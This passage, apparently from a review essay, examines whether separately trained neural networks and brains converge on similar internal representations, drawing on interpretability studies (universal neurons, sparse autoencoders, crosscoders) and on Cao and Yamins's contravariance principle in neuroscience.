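The researchers took evolved networks that drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted each into an ordinary layered network that performed the same computation, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent, the trained networks' pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

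The hidden units of the two networks differed. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and changing certain single weights opened the mouth or closed an eye. In the trained network, the two halves of the face became symmetric only at the output layer, and changing a weight usually distorted the skull and broke its symmetry. If one thinks of the two halves as two tasks, the trained network used partly separate machinery for each, although one mechanism would have been enough.

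Kumar and colleagues tested two objections. The first was that the unusual mixture of activation functions in Picbreeder networks could have caused the disorder, but networks made only of ReLUs were also fractured. The second was that order might be present along directions that combine several units. Displaying the main directions of variation made the trained skull network look only slightly more organized, and changing the weights in random directions still produced meaningless distortions. The last two results make it unlikely that a simple change of coordinates would reveal order, though they do not test every such change.

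The comparison is still weak evidence against the Anna Karenina argument. People evolved the first set of networks by choosing pictures over many generations, and people tend to like symmetry. More importantly, each trained network learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might lead a network to unify its treatment of the two halves, or might only produce more fracture with better accuracy, but they leave the experiment to future work. They also compared evolved networks with trained ones, not trained networks with each other, and two trained networks could be fractured in the same way.

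Their examples from language models are similarly ambiguous. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave a wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for counting objects and animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but it may have learned either one procedure for everything or separate procedures that all work.

Later experiments show that fracture depends on how a network is built and trained. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, then continued training. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining features became more clearly symmetric. Removing the same number of weights by other methods did not have this effect, and the benefit peaked at a depth that varied by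 picture.

In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalized the first when its activations were hard to reconstruct. This produced more regular features in the butterfly network. They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which such models typically memorize their training examples long before they can solve new problems. With both the penalty and weight decay, the median run reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone.

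A stricter standard of competence might exclude fractured solutions. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained networks on part of their inputs, alternating between a changed target and the original, then measured the error on the remaining inputs. Unified networks forgot much less than fractured networks with the same initial output, provided the changes suited the unified networks' structure. Models that must keep learning may therefore face more pressure to share machinery than models with a fixed set of tasks.

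Even models without fractured knowledge could unify what they know in different ways. Lehman and Stanley use the example of $|x|$ on the interval from −1 to 1. One network may treat it as two straight lines that continue forever, and another as part of a repeating triangular wave. Both representations are unified and fit the data perfectly, but they predict different values outside the interval. Eliminating fracture would remove one source of variety without guaranteeing that models converge.

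### Mixture-of-experts language models

The mixture of experts is the closest design among language models to the side-by-side construction. Some of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The router learns how to divide the tokens during training, and this division need not match what a person would call separate tasks. The experts usually read from and add to a common vector that the next layer uses, so they can share representations even though they compute separately.

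Kumar and colleagues conjecture that experts might keep unrelated abilities from interfering with each other, or that several experts might have to learn the same principle independently. The experts might also be so large that the division makes little difference. Kumar and colleagues say only careful experiments can settle which is right. To bear on the Anna Karenina argument, those experiments would have to compare separately trained models, because specialized experts would make models differ only if the models divided the work differently or solved the same parts in different ways.

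### When modularity defeats the argument

Separate machinery prevents convergence if the following conditions hold together:

1. The model has room for separate parts, or it uses few of them at a time and can store them in superposition.
2. Training gives little reward for sharing, for example because each task has plenty of data and duplicate machinery carries no significant penalty.
3. The separate parts have several solutions that differ by the chosen measure of likeness, or the measure is sensitive to how often a model stores the same variable.
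4. Different training runs choose different solutions for the parts, or divide the tasks between parts in different ways.

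## Spare capacity and features that only one model has

Two models can solve the same tasks in the same way and still differ in what else they store. If a layer with 64 units needs only two dimensions to store latitude and longitude, the other 62 are spare capacity, and the tasks don't constrain what they hold. A competent model's representation can therefore combine shared features that the tasks require with features that only one model has.

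### What can fill the remaining dimensions

A network's starting weights are random, so its units respond to inputs even before training. Training changes these responses only where doing so reduces the error or a penalty, so parts of the random start can survive. Other features that only one model has come from the training data. A model trained on a misprinted atlas may store the misprint. One model may recognize cities that have changed their names, while another had too few examples to learn this. A model may also have a task that the other lacks, such as estimating a city's population.

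Only some of these features affect the model's answers. Removing a feature left over from random initialization changes nothing, and Yamins and Nayebi's theorems use the fact that a network can do without such unused axes. Removing the population feature makes the model worse at one of its tasks. Yet a comparison with a model that has neither feature would count both as private.

Only the unused feature is a problem for the Anna Karenina argument, because it contradicts the premise that models represent little beyond what their tasks require. The population feature reflects a difference in tasks. According to the argument, the other model would store the same information if it also had to estimate populations.

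### How private dimensions affect CKA

Suppose that two models both store the same two uncorrelated variables with unit variance. Each model also has one private dimension with standard deviation *s*, uncorrelated with everything else. Only the two shared variables contribute to the numerator of linear CKA, which is 1² + 1² = 2. Each model's own norm in the denominator is $\sqrt{1+1+s^4}$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2}{2+s^4}$$

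| Standard deviation *s* of the private dimension | Private share of each model's variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.02 |

The shared core is identical in every row, without the rescaling that can also lower the score. CKA can therefore be low even when the models share a perfect core, and it can still reach 0.97 when each model has a private feature.

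Private variance lowers CKA much less when it is spread over many weak features than when it comes from a single strong one. If each model has 100 private dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, they again make up 82 per cent of its variance, but CKA is 0.71 instead of 0.02.

A linear regression from one model to the other avoids this problem if it treats each dimension separately. It predicts the two shared dimensions perfectly and the private one not at all, whatever the value of *s*. Researchers have therefore measured how much of a representation is shared by comparing models one unit, feature or dimension at a time.

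### Neurons that recur across training runs

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of the same design from different seeds, with accuracies between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent. For each unit in one network, they searched the same layer of another network for the unit whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, 17 per cent of the units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The figures for the next four layers were 37, 63, 92 and 75 per cent.

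A unit without a partner may still represent something that both networks represent. One network might use six units to represent the variety of human faces and another five, so one unit would have no partner even though both networks cover the same range. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. In the first two layers, sums of a few units (on average about five in the first layer and three in the second) predicted nearly as well as sums of all the units. In the three later layers, even sums of all the units predicted poorly, and the researchers could not tell whether the features existed in only one network or the fitting had failed. They concluded that the networks share a core of features but that each also learns some rare features of its own.

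Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using their activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models, then subtracted the highest correlation they got after randomly mixing that model's neurons together. They counted a neuron as universal if this difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5.

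Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 (about 1.3 per cent) met this standard. The share was 4.16 per cent in a small GPT-2 and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, which is from another model family. Many of the universal neurons had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a preceding comma and another to medical text. The universal neurons also tended to have large weights, which weight decay penalises, so they probably do something useful.

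The other 95 to 99 per cent of neurons may still help represent features that the models share. If two models store the same feature along a direction that combines many neurons, no single neuron passes the test. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74 per cent a quarter of the way through training to 5.71 per cent at three quarters, and more than 80 per cent of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while the researchers report that switching off all the others changed them very little. If so, these models hardly need about 94 per cent of their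 neurons, which is surprising enough to require replication, particularly since the study used only 5 million tokens.

### Matching features between language models

Researchers can compare features that are spread over many neurons by training a sparse autoencoder on each model and looking for features that match. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, and its coefficient indicates how strongly the feature is present.

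However, the features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, of which only 30 per cent were shared. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used a stricter test, which required two features to be each other's closest match, and found that only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent passed. Both studies compared a model with itself, so none of the mismatch came from features that only one model has. A low match rate between two different models is therefore evidence of such features only if it is clearly below the rate between autoencoders trained on the same model.

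In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unmatched features are. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other autoencoders had a similar direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. Most features recurred either in nearly every autoencoder or, less often, in almost none.

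The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But together the unstable features occupied nearly the same region of the activation space in each autoencoder, so they were not simply noise. Each autoencoder divided that region differently. An unmatched feature can therefore belong to a shared subspace, as in the example of the face units.

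Matching directions may not be enough to show that two features are the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also testing whether removing each feature has the same effect on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, a larger share of matched pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

An alternative to matching is to train one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each feature has a separate direction in each model but is meant to respond to the same text in all of them. The shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1 per cent for four separate dictionaries. Its features' activations also correlated 1.8 times as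 strongly across models as those of features trained separately and then matched.

Training rewards this kind of agreement, so adding a new model without changing the dictionary is a more demanding test. Ognev and colleagues left each of the four models out of the initial training and attached it later. On average, the dictionary explained 98 per cent as much variance as a dictionary made for that model alone. The result for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, was 97 per cent.

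This is good evidence for a large shared core, at least in small models that read English text. It is weaker evidence about the features that only one model has. Explained variance, like CKA, gives little weight to faint features, and both kinds of dictionary left almost a fifth of the variance unexplained. The models also used their shared features differently. Scores for how each feature relates to a model's input and output correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48 between models.

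*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used a single dictionary for four language models and likewise found partial agreement. For each of 590 features, it compared the inputs that activated the feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap, measured as the number of inputs common to both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.569. Two sets of equal size with this overlap share about 73 per cent of their inputs.

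### Crosscoders and their artefacts

A crosscoder also learns one dictionary for two models, but researchers use it mainly to find differences between them. Each feature has one direction per model. If its direction in one model has near-zero length, the feature appears to be exclusive to the other model.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version trained for conversation. The standard crosscoder classed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most were also present in the base model. One cause was that the training penalty could shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even though the base model used the feature weakly. The other was that the crosscoder could represent one concept by a "chat-only" feature in the chat model and by a combination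 of other features in the base model.

To detect these errors, the researchers measured how well each supposedly exclusive feature helped to reconstruct the base model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs instead of penalizing the lengths of directions. This version made far fewer of these errors. Its chat-only features included some that responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

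The chat model uses these private features. The researchers added the more exclusive half of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Over the first nine tokens analyzed, this reduced the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own by 50 per cent, while adding the less exclusive half reduced it by only 6 per cent. These features serve a task the base model was not trained on, so they do not count against the Anna Karenina argument.

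In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to models with different architectures. A standard crosscoder tends to favour shared features, because it learns each feature by reducing the reconstruction error of both models at once. They therefore reserved some features for each model alone. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version found more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives.

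Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature changed what the model wrote on that subject. To check that such features were exclusive to one model, they translated them into the other model with a separately trained linear map and compared the effects. Many features had no similar effect after translation. But they decided in advance how many features to reserve as exclusive, 5 per cent in this comparison, so the method can identify exclusive features but can't measure how common they are.

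Crosscoders might also overstate what models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture of experts. The crosscoder classed 18,940 features as shared because their directions had similar lengths in both models, but many of these directions were nearly perpendicular and some were opposite. The paper concludes that the crosscoder overestimates shared structure. This evidence is weak if the two models were trained from different starting points, because their coordinates would then be unrelated and the same feature could easily have perpendicular directions in the two models.

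### Universal dimensions in vision models

In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) applied the regression approach to more than 200,000 dimensions of image networks. They divided each layer's activity into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them, and measured how well other networks could predict each component. One set of networks differed only in their random seeds, another in architecture and a third in training task.

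In all three sets, most components had scores near 0 (private) and a small minority had scores near 1 (universal). Chen and Bonner suggest that the private components could be left over from random initialization or could be strategies that one network learned on its own, but their data do not show which. The universal components also matched human brain activity best.

Shared dimensions can come from the images rather than the tasks. Even untrained networks with random weights had some dimensions in common, because natural images have regularities that random filters detect. These dimensions matched brain activity less well than those of trained networks.

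The finding that most components are private comes from counting every component equally, including faint ones, along which activity varies little. Faint components are also harder to predict from a limited number of images, so some may look private when they are shared. Faint dimensions can be shared, at least in people. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that activity in the visual cortex is spread over a very large number of dimensions, from strong to faint, and that different people share these dimensions.

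Mahner, Lam and colleagues examined 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They described each model by 50 dimensions that together approximate its similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects. They scored each of the 8,100 dimensions by how closely it matched its best counterparts in the other models. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at a median of 0.84, so the method could have detected much closer matches than even the most universal dimensions showed.

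Human raters found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. But the least universal dimensions contributed about as much to the models' similarity tables as the universal ones did so, in terms of the CKA example, their *s* is not small. This does not show whether the models use them.

### Does extra capacity make models more or less alike?

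A larger model has more room for features that only it has, and its tasks may leave more of its dimensions free. Theiss and colleagues showed that wider networks can compute the same function with a wider range of similarity scores. But a larger model could also use the extra room for structure that helps with its tasks and that smaller models had no room for.

Suppose that 20 rare topics each require their own feature, and that two small models each have room for only 10 of these features, learned at random. On average the models share five, so half of each model's rare features are absent from the other. Two larger models with room for 18 share about 16, and models with room for all 20 share them all. Any capacity beyond that is spare. On this account, extra capacity makes models more alike until they have learned every feature that helps with their tasks, and may make them less alike afterwards.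 Language has so many rare topics that even very large models may not reach that point.

The size of the shared core and the fraction of the model it occupies can also change in opposite directions. If the core grows from 100 of 200 dimensions to 300 of 800, models share three times as many dimensions, but the shared fraction falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. A study that reports only the fraction would not show this growth.

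The measurements do not settle which prediction is right. Universal neurons were rarer in the medium GPT-2 than in the small one, and Gurnee and colleagues mention size as a possible reason. But Pythia-160M is close in size to the small GPT-2 and had about as few universal neurons as the medium one. Mahner and colleagues found that neither the size of a vision model nor its performance explained how universal its dimensions were. By contrast, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks were more alike on artificial classification tasks. A clear test would train several seeds at each of several sizes on the same data, then count the features that affect the models' answers, both those that models share and those that only one model has.

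### What pruning and bottlenecks could show

One could test whether features without a counterpart in another model matter by pruning only those features from a trained network and measuring the effect on every task. Li and colleagues proposed such a test in 2015. If performance stays the same, the features were probably unused, although a network may also contain duplicates that can replace one another. Removing all the duplicates together would reveal this.

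The test also has to use the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. If a feature is essential for only one input in 10,000, removing it lowers average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the feature looks unused. If removing it lowers accuracy on those strongly activating inputs, the feature is useful, even if the other model lacks it.

A second experiment would be to prune two separately trained models until their performance begins to fall, and compare them with each other before and after pruning. If most of their differences were in unused dimensions, the pruned models should be more alike. If they are as different as before, the differences probably lie in parts that the models use.

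The choice of pruning method could affect the result. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* compared two methods for removing individual weights and found that one consistently preserved more of the original features. Pruning also made autoencoder features harder to reproduce. In a Llama model, the match rate between autoencoders trained with different seeds fell from 2.3 to 1.1 per cent after one method removed half the weights. Since these autoencoders were trained on the same pruned model, the result does not show whether two pruned models become more alike, but it does suggest that matching autoencoder features would be a poor way to test this.

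A bottleneck limits a representation to a fixed number of dimensions during training. In the CKA example, researchers could retrain both models with two dimensions instead of three. If both still solve all their tasks, the private dimensions were unnecessary, and the new representations should be linearly equivalent. If one model gets worse at a task that the other wasn't trained on, its private dimension was useful. Researchers could then train both models on the combined tasks, with a bottleneck just wide enough to solve them, to test whether the other model learns the missing feature.

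## The contravariance principle in models of the brain

Two networks trained from different seeds usually share a design, a training method and a dataset, and any of these could make them alike. An animal's brain has much less in common with an artificial network. If hard tasks leave only a few workable representations, a network trained on a task that an animal performs should still represent its inputs much as the animal's brain does. Neuroscientists had tested this prediction for years before Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle to explain why it so often held.

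### Predicting neurons from a trained network

In goal-driven modelling, researchers train a network on a task that an animal can perform, such as recognizing objects in photographs, without using any brain data. They then present new pictures both to the network and to an animal whose neurons they are recording, and fit a linear map from one of the network's layers to the neurons:

$$\hat y(x)=W\,r(x)+b$$

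Here $r(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for picture *x*, and $\hat y(x)$ lists the predicted responses, one per neuron. The researchers fit *W* and *b* on some of the pictures and test the predictions on the rest. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allows. If the correlation is 0.4 and the limit is 0.8, the score is 0.5.

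Critics object that fitting a map makes the match too easy. In the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) reply that researchers should relate a model to a brain by the same principles they use to relate one animal's brain to another's. But the map runs only from the network to the brain, so the score does not fall if the network also represents many things that the neurons do not respond to. A high score means that the neurons' responses can be predicted linearly from the layer, which is a weaker relation than linear equivalence.

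In 2014, Yamins and colleagues applied the method to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the primate visual system important for recognizing objects. Networks trained to recognize objects predicted the responses of IT neurons far better than earlier models had, and their middle layers best predicted V4, an area that processes visual signals before they reach IT. The networks also predicted IT better than an idealized model that knew every object's category, so they had more in common with IT than the ability to categorize objects correctly. Yamins and Nayebi list later successes of the same kind in hearing, touch, movement, navigation and language.

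### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021; journal version 2024) explain these results in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer and less varied the networks that can solve it, and the more likely any two of them, or a network and a brain, are to be similar.

They contrast two tasks. In the first, a network has to tell apart two simple shapes on a plain grey background. Very different networks can do this, perhaps even one that only compares the number of dark pixels. In the second, a network has to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Far fewer networks can do this, because they must separate similar objects and still recognize the same object from different angles and distances.

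Cao and Yamins define task *A* as harder than task *B* if every solution to *A* also solves *B*, or, in terms of solution sets, if $S(A)\subseteq S(B)$. They admit that this definition makes the principle a tautology, like the rule that adding a task can never enlarge the solution set, but they defend the principle as a source of practical advice.

This definition leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. A network that stores only latitude can't answer questions about longitude, and vice versa, so neither task is harder than the other. Object recognition and speech recognition are unranked for the same reason. Even comparing object recognition with telling two shapes apart is difficult, because a network that names 1,000 kinds of object may have no output for "circle" or "triangle". It could probably distinguish them with a new linear readout, but whether every competent object recognizer could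 do so is an empirical question. The definition clearly ranks two tasks only when one contains the other, as a test of both coordinates contains a test of latitude.

A task that is difficult in the everyday sense may still have many different solutions. Cao and Yamins regard object recognition as highly constraining partly because researchers tried many approaches that failed, but those failures suggest only that solutions are rare. If only one in a million settings of a network's weights solved a task, random search would nearly always fail. Yet among a trillion settings, a million would still work, and these could differ greatly from one another.

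The claim about similarity doesn't follow from the tautology either. A harder task can leave fewer but more dispersed solutions, as in the earlier example with solutions at 0, 1, 9 and 10. Yamins and Nayebi's 2026 formal version of the principle uses a different, numerical measure of difficulty and applies to minimal networks.

### Similarity by descent

Even if all the animals that can perform a task have similar brains, the task may not be the reason. Cao and Yamins describe four possible evolutionary histories and expect trained networks to resemble brains in only two of them.

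| History | What evolution could have produced | What it did produce | Should a competent network resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single route | One solution, reachable by one path | That solution, in one group of related species | Yes |
| Convergence | Only similar solutions, reachable by several paths | Similar solutions in distantly related species | Yes |
| Accident | Several different solutions | Only one of them | No |
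| Diversity | Several different solutions | Several of them | No |

Macaques and humans may have similar visual areas simply because they inherited them from a common ancestor. This is path dependence, in which earlier steps limit later ones, and it can produce similarity without any pressure from the task. Comparing living species alone therefore cannot show whether evolution had only one route available or took one of several by accident, because related species would share the solution either way. Trained networks offer a way to investigate, since researchers can repeat the training as often as they like. But even if evolution had only one route, we should expect networks to match brains only if the task itself rules out the alternatives. If genetics rules them out, gradient descent may still find them.

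Artificial networks have a history too. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, grew out of ideas about the visual cortex. Cao and Yamins stress that the engineers who built the best models knew hardly any neuroscience, but concede that these engineers may have used designs that originated in neuroscience.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024), fully convolutional networks predicted neural responses quite well even before training. Vision transformers, which build in fewer assumptions about images, started lower and needed more data to reach similar scores. They are therefore better evidence that training, rather than design, can make a model resemble the brain.

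### From matching activity to matching mechanism

Cao and Yamins use an analogy from the philosophy of science to support the inference from good predictions to a shared mechanism. The no-miracles argument is that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. The argument is most persuasive when a prediction is difficult. For example, Watson and Crick's model of DNA implied a particular pattern of spots on X-ray photographs, and a very different molecule would probably not have produced that pattern.

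Cao and Yamins argue that predicting neural responses is difficult in this sense because there are vastly more ways to get them wrong than right. They point out that the correctly matched layer of a trained network did better than several controls, including untrained networks, layers that corresponded to other brain areas, and even neurons from other brain areas.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the form of such reasoning. In their reconstruction, researchers assume that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do. They then observe that a model correlates and conclude that it does what humans do. That assumption implies that a model which does not do what humans do cannot correlate with human data, but researchers do not draw this inference. When a tiny change to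 a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon, they adjust the network or its training and continue to use such networks as models of vision.

A model that works like the brain should correlate with brain data, but inferring the mechanism from the correlation affirms the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained. Guest and Martin add that very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. An extreme case is Braun and colleagues' network, whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

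The objection is correct as a point about deductive logic. But the no-miracles argument is about probability, and Guest and Martin do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. The argument's strength depends on how often a network with a different mechanism would predict the neurons equally well. Suppose that a network has a 20 per cent chance of sharing the brain's mechanism, and a 90 per cent chance of a high score if it does. A high score then raises the probability of a shared mechanism to 92 per cent if a network with a different mechanism would have a 2 per cent chance of scoring as high, but to only 27 per cent if that chance is 60 per cent.

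Cao and Yamins's claim is also weaker than the syllogism's conclusion. They call their strategy a heuristic that does not work in every situation, and they do not claim that any task has a unique solution. They recommend that when two systems solve the same challenging task, researchers take seriously the possibility that the systems share deep similarities, and then look for them. The logical objection does not apply to this advice, but the advice is worth following only if researchers usually find such similarities.

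### Does better performance still bring better predictions?

If harder tasks force networks to become more like brains, the networks that perform best should also best predict neurons' responses, and for several years they did. In one early comparison, networks' accuracy at recognizing objects had a correlation of 0.92 with how well they predicted the responses of IT neurons, although the relationship was weaker among the most accurate networks.

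Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The most accurate networks had become worse at predicting IT. A network with 74.3 per cent accuracy predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9 per cent. The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, shown at many positions, and came from areas chosen for their response to faces. But the researchers found the same decline in three other IT datasets from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict brain data.

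*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that the best models' Brain-Score results rose with their accuracy on ImageNet until accuracy reached about 70 per cent, where the models explained about half of the variance in IT responses. Beyond that point, the scores fell as accuracy rose. A network from 2023 that surpassed humans at recognizing objects matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

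In the earlier study, Linsley and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained six networks to recognize objects based on the parts of each image that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the others, and the extra training did not reduce their accuracy. So there are accurate solutions closer to the brain that ordinary training on object recognition had not produced. The additional constraint came from human behaviour rather than from a harder recognition task.

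The networks in these comparisons differed in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 of their own, varying their design, their size and the number of training images. As training computation increased, the average score for predicting the responses of neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT levelled off, and the fitted curve approached a limit of 0.48. On that curve, a hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the remaining distance to the limit.

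By contrast, the networks' behaviour, measured by which objects they confused, kept becoming more like that of primates. The curve fitted to behaviour did not level off below a perfect match. Networks can thus answer more and more like primates, mistakes included, while their fit to the neurons hardly improves. One would expect this if the task allowed several kinds of inner representation.

Newer results are more favourable to the principle. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the comparison to eight datasets from monkeys and humans. Networks' accuracy correlated positively with how well they predicted brain activity in every region tested. In one set of monkey recordings, the correlation was 0.62 for V1, 0.78 for V4 and 0.82 for IT. Among networks with at least 40 per cent accuracy, the correlation between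 accuracy and the average prediction score over all eight datasets was still 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on another collection of photographs.

These correlations do not rule out a decline among the most accurate networks. The range begins at 40 per cent, so it includes many networks below the 70 per cent at which Linsley, Feng and Serre saw the trend reverse, and a rise below that point could hide a flat or falling stretch above it. Linsley, Feng and Serre also followed the best-predicting networks at each level of accuracy, whereas a correlation reflects all the networks. However, Gokce and colleagues included some larger networks trained on as many as 2.2 billion images, and the scores of these networks stayed near the plateau. In these studies, the gains from better performance shrink or stop, and whether they turn into losses seems to depend on the networks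 and recordings.

The height of the plateau is also a poor measure of how much networks differ from brains. When Gokce and colleagues used more brain data to fit the linear map, the scores rose steadily. For four of the eight datasets, their fitted curves reached a perfect score with unlimited data. Part of the gap therefore comes from having too few recordings.

They also trained networks partly on brain data. In one small vision transformer, the average neural score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy at recognizing objects fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. The same pattern appeared in four other networks. The changes are small, but they suggest that the best representation for recognizing objects is not quite the best match for the brain.

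### Different networks with equal scores

The no-miracles argument is weaker if very different networks predict the brain equally well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. In most visual regions, several models with different designs, training data and objectives scored about as well as the best one. With a linear map, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, partly because a single person's scan is noisy. The average of the other nine people's scans was a substantially better predictor than a single scan.

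Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. For each brain region, they measured how closely its activity in one person matched the activity of every visual region in another person. One person's V1, for instance, should match another's V1 much better than it matches their late areas. These patterns were very consistent across people. A model layer that resembles V1 should show the same pattern as V1, but no model reproduced the patterns as well as another human brain did. The family of video models with the highest overall scores did poorly on this test for most regions.

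*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from scans of eight people who viewed the same photographs. It separates brain activity into dimensions that recur when a person sees the same picture again, then measures how well a model predicts each one. A model can have a good overall score and still fail to predict dimensions that other people's brains predict.

The order of the layers is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity into a network's layers to test whether the network could still categorize objects. With activity from early visual areas, it could do so only when the researchers mapped that activity to a late layer. This result would be unexpected if each layer did the work of one brain area.

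Höfling and colleagues suggest that the earlier link between accuracy and neural prediction may have come from general features of natural images that brains and networks both pick up, rather than from a shared way of recognizing objects. Their own comparison offers some support. It included 26 networks of one design that had learned different tasks from the same four million indoor photographs, and all 26 scored below the other models. The narrow range of images may have mattered more than the choice of task.

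In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) attribute similarities between systems' representations to overlapping constraints, such as similar senses, goals, experience and energy budgets. They regard many differences between systems as adaptations rather than errors. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, and many image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape.

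Cao and Yamins can accept most of this, because they too expect different solutions when tasks and resources differ. But that expectation makes their principle hard to test on brains. If a network predicts neurons well, its defenders can conclude that its task resembles the one that shaped the brain, and if it predicts them badly, that the tasks differ. Brain data could count against the principle only if researchers had a separate way to measure how similar the tasks are.

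### Hard tasks and barely sufficient networks

Cao and Yamins advise researchers to use challenging, natural tasks from the start, both to train networks and to compare them with brains, even if the networks then perform less well. Experimental neuroscientists often start with the simplest form of a task and move on to realistic versions once they understand it. But a simplified task may have many unrelated solutions, so a model that fits the data need not work like the brain.

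One result from Gokce and Schrimpf fits this advice. Training networks on handwritten digits hardly improved their predictions of neural activity, while training on varied photographs improved them a great deal. But the two datasets differ in their images as well as in the difficulty of their tasks. A cleaner test would keep the images the same and change only the task.

Cao and Yamins also recommend networks that are just large enough for the task. They mention the fruit fly, in which a small and apparently near-optimal circuit supports simple but robust navigation. Some evidence supports this advice too. Gokce and Schrimpf found that larger networks of the same family needed many more images to predict neurons equally well.

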